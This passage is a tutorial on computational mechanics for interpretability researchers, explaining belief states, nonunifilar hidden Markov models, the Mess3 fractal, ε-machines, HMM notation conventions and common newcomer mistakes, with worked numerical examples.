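Shai says that neuroscientists in his area, himself included, used to call the cortex a predictive model but picture a generative one. They knew that prediction also required inference, but treated it as a detail. Inference can make a predictive model much larger than a generative one. Mess3's generator has only three states, but an observer can have infinitely many different beliefs about which state it is in. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) describes such an infinite set as typical of processes whose generators aren't unifilar.

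*What is computational mechanics*, by a Dovetail fellow, explains why a small generator doesn't help. The generator's hidden state can reveal more about the future than the causal state does, but an observer can't work out the hidden state from past symbols.

A reader of the LessWrong post by Shai and colleagues put the same idea in human terms. A language model imitating a person in conversation has to keep a probability for every internal state the person might be in, while the person is in only one. In this respect, emulating Einstein is harder than being Einstein. The model also has to keep updating these probabilities on what it has written, because the only random choices in ordinary text generation are the tokens. The reader suggested that the model could drop the probabilities once it starts writing, which would work if it picked one hidden state at random and ran the generator from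 there.

An observer can't predict the Simple Nonunifilar Source perfectly by remembering only which of its two hidden states is more likely. State B is more likely both after a 0 followed by two 1s and after a 0 followed by three 1s, but the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 1/3 in the first case and 3/8 in the second.

Some people overcorrect. In the same thread, one commenter argued that a two-state HMM can need a predictor with infinitely many states, so no architecture could learn it. Another replied that a program can update its probabilities after each symbol, using a fixed number of calculations. Infinitely many sets of probabilities are possible, but the program has to store only the current set. The first commenter withdrew the claim as "absolutely and embarrasingly wrong".

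After the first 0, a program needs to store only the count of 1s since the last 0 to predict the Simple Nonunifilar Source perfectly. This single number has no upper limit, but long runs of 1s are rare.

Mess3 has three hidden states and three symbols, so a list of three probabilities could be a belief about the hidden state or a forecast of the next symbol. One commenter asked whether finding one in a network is equivalent to finding the other. It is for Mess3, but not for processes where different beliefs give the same forecast.

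In a footnote to their walkthrough *Towards understanding the representation of belief state*, a MATS applicant writes that they did not find it obvious that a belief about the hidden state is all an observer needs. It is enough because, once the hidden state is known, earlier symbols don't help predict the future any further. The observer can therefore average the forecasts from each hidden state, weighted by the belief.

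*After one A, the Mess3 belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). What is the forecast for the next symbol?* The forecast is about (0.674, 0.163, 0.163). It differs from the belief because the machine might change state and doesn't always emit its state's most likely symbol.

### A picture of beliefs has no arrows

The fractal shows the beliefs involved in inference but not how they are updated, and newcomers can easily mistake it for the whole process. When Filan asked whether one could get from the fractal to the belief dynamics, Riechers replied that the points are the beliefs, "not the dynamic among the beliefs". Shai and colleagues list as a limitation that their experiment tested whether the network represents the beliefs, but not whether it carries out the updates.

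Part of the confusion comes from how researchers make the picture. One reader understood that a probe gives a single point for each run of the network, and asked where the other points came from. They come from other inputs. Researchers plot the points from every input together, so the picture doesn't show which belief followed which.

Another reader wrote a guide to the post's diagrams after struggling with them. In the diagrams of the generator and the mixed-state presentation, only the arrows matter and the circles could go anywhere on the page, whereas in the triangle only position matters. The guide also advises readers to ignore the labels on the circles at first, because several pasts can lead to the same belief. For the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, a circle labelled 11 could equally be labelled 010.

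A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's explainer, *Why would belief states have a fractal structure*, had a different misunderstanding. They thought that repeatedly applying the shrinking maps would trap the belief state in one tiny corner of the fractal. That would happen if each map acted only within the small triangle the belief state had just entered. But each map acts on the whole triangle, so one new symbol can move the belief state from one corner region to another.

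The Golden Mean Process and the Even Process give identical plots of an observer's long-run beliefs once the early beliefs are left out. In both plots, the observer is at (1, 0) two-thirds of the time and at (0, 1) one-third of the time. The processes differ in which symbol moves the observer between these points, which the plots don't show.

### "Causal" and "deterministic"

Interpretability researchers usually apply "causal" to interventions, in which they change an activation and watch the output, but a causal state is only a class of pasts with the same forecast. *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (2009) keeps the standard name but warns that "prediction and causation are different issues".

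According to *Causal blankets* (2020), causal states are guaranteed to support counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something had been different, only if the researcher observes the whole system. Otherwise, the paper recommends reading "causal" in the sense of Granger causality, where one thing Granger-causes another if knowing its past improves forecasts of the other. For example, a falling barometer can Granger-cause a storm because it helps predict one, even though pushing the needle down wouldn't bring rain.

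Suppose the Golden Mean machine prints a 1 and someone secretly changes it to a 0. The observer now predicts a 1 with certainty, but she will be right only half the time. The machine is still in state A, because changing the printed symbol has no effect on it.

The older papers use "deterministic" to mean unifilar, as automata theory does. Shalizi and Crutchfield admit that the word is "often confusing", since even simple Markov chains are deterministic in this sense. Riechers prefers "unifilar", which he explains as following a single thread through the states.

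Newcomers can confuse determinism in the automata sense with predictable output. A machine is deterministic in this sense if its current state and the symbol it prints determine its next state. A one-state machine that prints fair coin tosses is therefore deterministic, because it always returns to the same state. If a two-state machine always prints 1 and moves between its states at random, its output is perfectly predictable, but it is nondeterministic because a 1 can lead to either state.

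### Infinite pasts and short contexts

The physicists' courses and *What is computational mechanics* assume a sequence with an infinite past and build up to the ε-machine. A newcomer who follows them may conclude that they should look for the ε-machine in a network. Riechers thinks belief updating is more important in networks, and that the ε-machine's prominence is partly an accident of the field's history.

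How much this matters depends on the length of the context. An observer of the Even Process who starts from π makes, on average, 3.2 of her first ten predictions before a 0 reveals the hidden state. Those predictions depend on the other two beliefs, so a researcher who looked for only the two causal states would have no target for them. In a context of a thousand symbols, the average rises only to 3.3, so the ε-machine covers nearly all the predictions. Riechers similarly allows that recurrent beliefs might matter to someone reading a long book.

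Newcomers can also choose the wrong starting belief. When Wentworth and Lorell tried to reproduce the fractal, they started from a random distribution, and Shai pointed out that an ideal observer starts from the stationary distribution. The choice makes little difference in a long Mess3 simulation, because the effect of the starting belief soon fades, but it makes a large difference in a ten-token experiment.

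If every training sequence comes from the Even Process machine and begins in state A, a researcher should expect only two different beliefs. An observer who has learned this starts at (1, 0) and is never uncertain about which state the machine is in.

### Translating the notation

The diagrams in the 2024 post show HMMs with symbols on the transitions. A commenter who was used to state-emitting HMMs asked whether they were HMMs at all. In the Even Process, each symbol is drawn together with the next state, because drawing them independently would sometimes produce blocks of 1s with odd length.

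Slides from a machine-learning course by Davide Bacciu show the version that many newcomers learn first. They keep transitions and emissions separate, and put the state being left in the column of the matrix instead of the row. Writing p for the belief as a column, the two systems compare like this:

| | Labelled matrices, beliefs as rows | Bacciu's notation, beliefs as columns |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of moving from i to j | entry (i, j) of T | A_ji |
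| Probability that state i emits x | no separate symbol | b_i(x) |
| Update, before rescaling | η′ = ηT(x) | p′_i = b_i(x) Σ_j A_ij p_j |

To turn the right-hand version into the left-hand one, set

**T(x)_ij = A_ji b_j(x)**

Using b_j(x) means the machine moves from i to j and then emits x from j, as in Mess3. If the machine emits before it moves, as in Wentworth and Lorell's explainer, b_i(x) replaces b_j(x). The belief is about the state that just emitted a symbol in the first case, and about the state that will emit the next one in the second.

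The casino from the HMM section shows the difference. Before any roll, the probabilities of the fair and loaded dice are (2/3, 1/3). A six is three times as likely from the loaded die, so after a six the belief about the die just rolled is (0.4, 0.6). The casino may then swap dice, so the belief about the die for the next roll is (0.44, 0.56). Either belief gives the correct forecast for the next roll if the programmer uses it consistently, but comparing a network with the wrong one introduces an error that the network did not cause.

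Newcomers sometimes get stuck on a formula because its notation is faulty. One commenter noticed that Wentworth and Lorell's update rule used the letter h both for the state being updated and for the states being summed over. When a formula seems to make no sense, it helps to rewrite it with a different letter for each variable and try it on a machine with two states.

One mistake is to update the belief by multiplying the matrix by a column instead of multiplying a row by the matrix. If a Mess3 observer starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and reads an A, its belief should become (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), but a program with this mistake reports (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). Rescaling makes the wrong numbers add up to 1 too, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the mistake.

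### How much mathematics to learn

In a LessWrong post, *Learn the mathematical structure, not the conceptual structure*, Shai describes a mistake he had made throughout his life, which was learning a subject's concepts without its mathematics. At the end of high school, he read popular accounts of quantum mechanics and could talk about Schrödinger's cat, but never felt that he understood the subject. Then he found a reference page that described the mathematics as a game with rules, in which the state is an arrow, a linear equation moves the arrow, and measurement sends it to one of a set of special directions with probabilities given by the squared sizes of dot products. He thinks people make the same mistake with predictive coding and category theory, which they discuss at length without learning how either works.

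Shai says there is value in exploring ideas without full formality, and he isn't asking for it. He recommends looking for the mathematical structure when someone is stuck or keeps having the same conversation.

The comments contain three objections. One is that all teaching begins with simplifications, so a learner can't start from the full mathematics. Another is that physicists who have mastered the equations of quantum mechanics still say they don't understand what is going on. The last is that, contrary to the advice, anyone who can't follow the mathematics of a theory shouldn't spend much time on its high-level ideas either.

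The first objection is fair, and the café's stamp card is one such simplification. The second is weak here, since a causal state has no meaning beyond its definition. The third need not discourage newcomers, because some of the mathematics is much easier than the rest. The belief update needs only small matrices. The dimension of a fractal set of beliefs needs much more, but a newcomer can do useful experiments without it.

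Someone can contribute to this research before mastering all of computational mechanics, as Shai's career shows. He came across the theory about eight years before the AXRP interview and says that he didn't understand it at all. Even as a co-founder of Simplex, he said he still didn't really have "the mathematical acumen to grok all of its complexities". He works with Riechers, who trained in the theory and relied on Shai to explain transformers. Before his doctorate, Riechers told a friend that he would like to work on computational mechanics but didn't know whether he was smart enough. Shai and Riechers are a small sample, and a favourable one because both succeeded.

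Some newcomers can explain what a belief state is but can't calculate one. For example, if an observer of the Even Process starts from π and sees 11, her belief is (2/3, 1/3), the same as at the start. Working through the two lines of arithmetic behind this result is enough to learn how.
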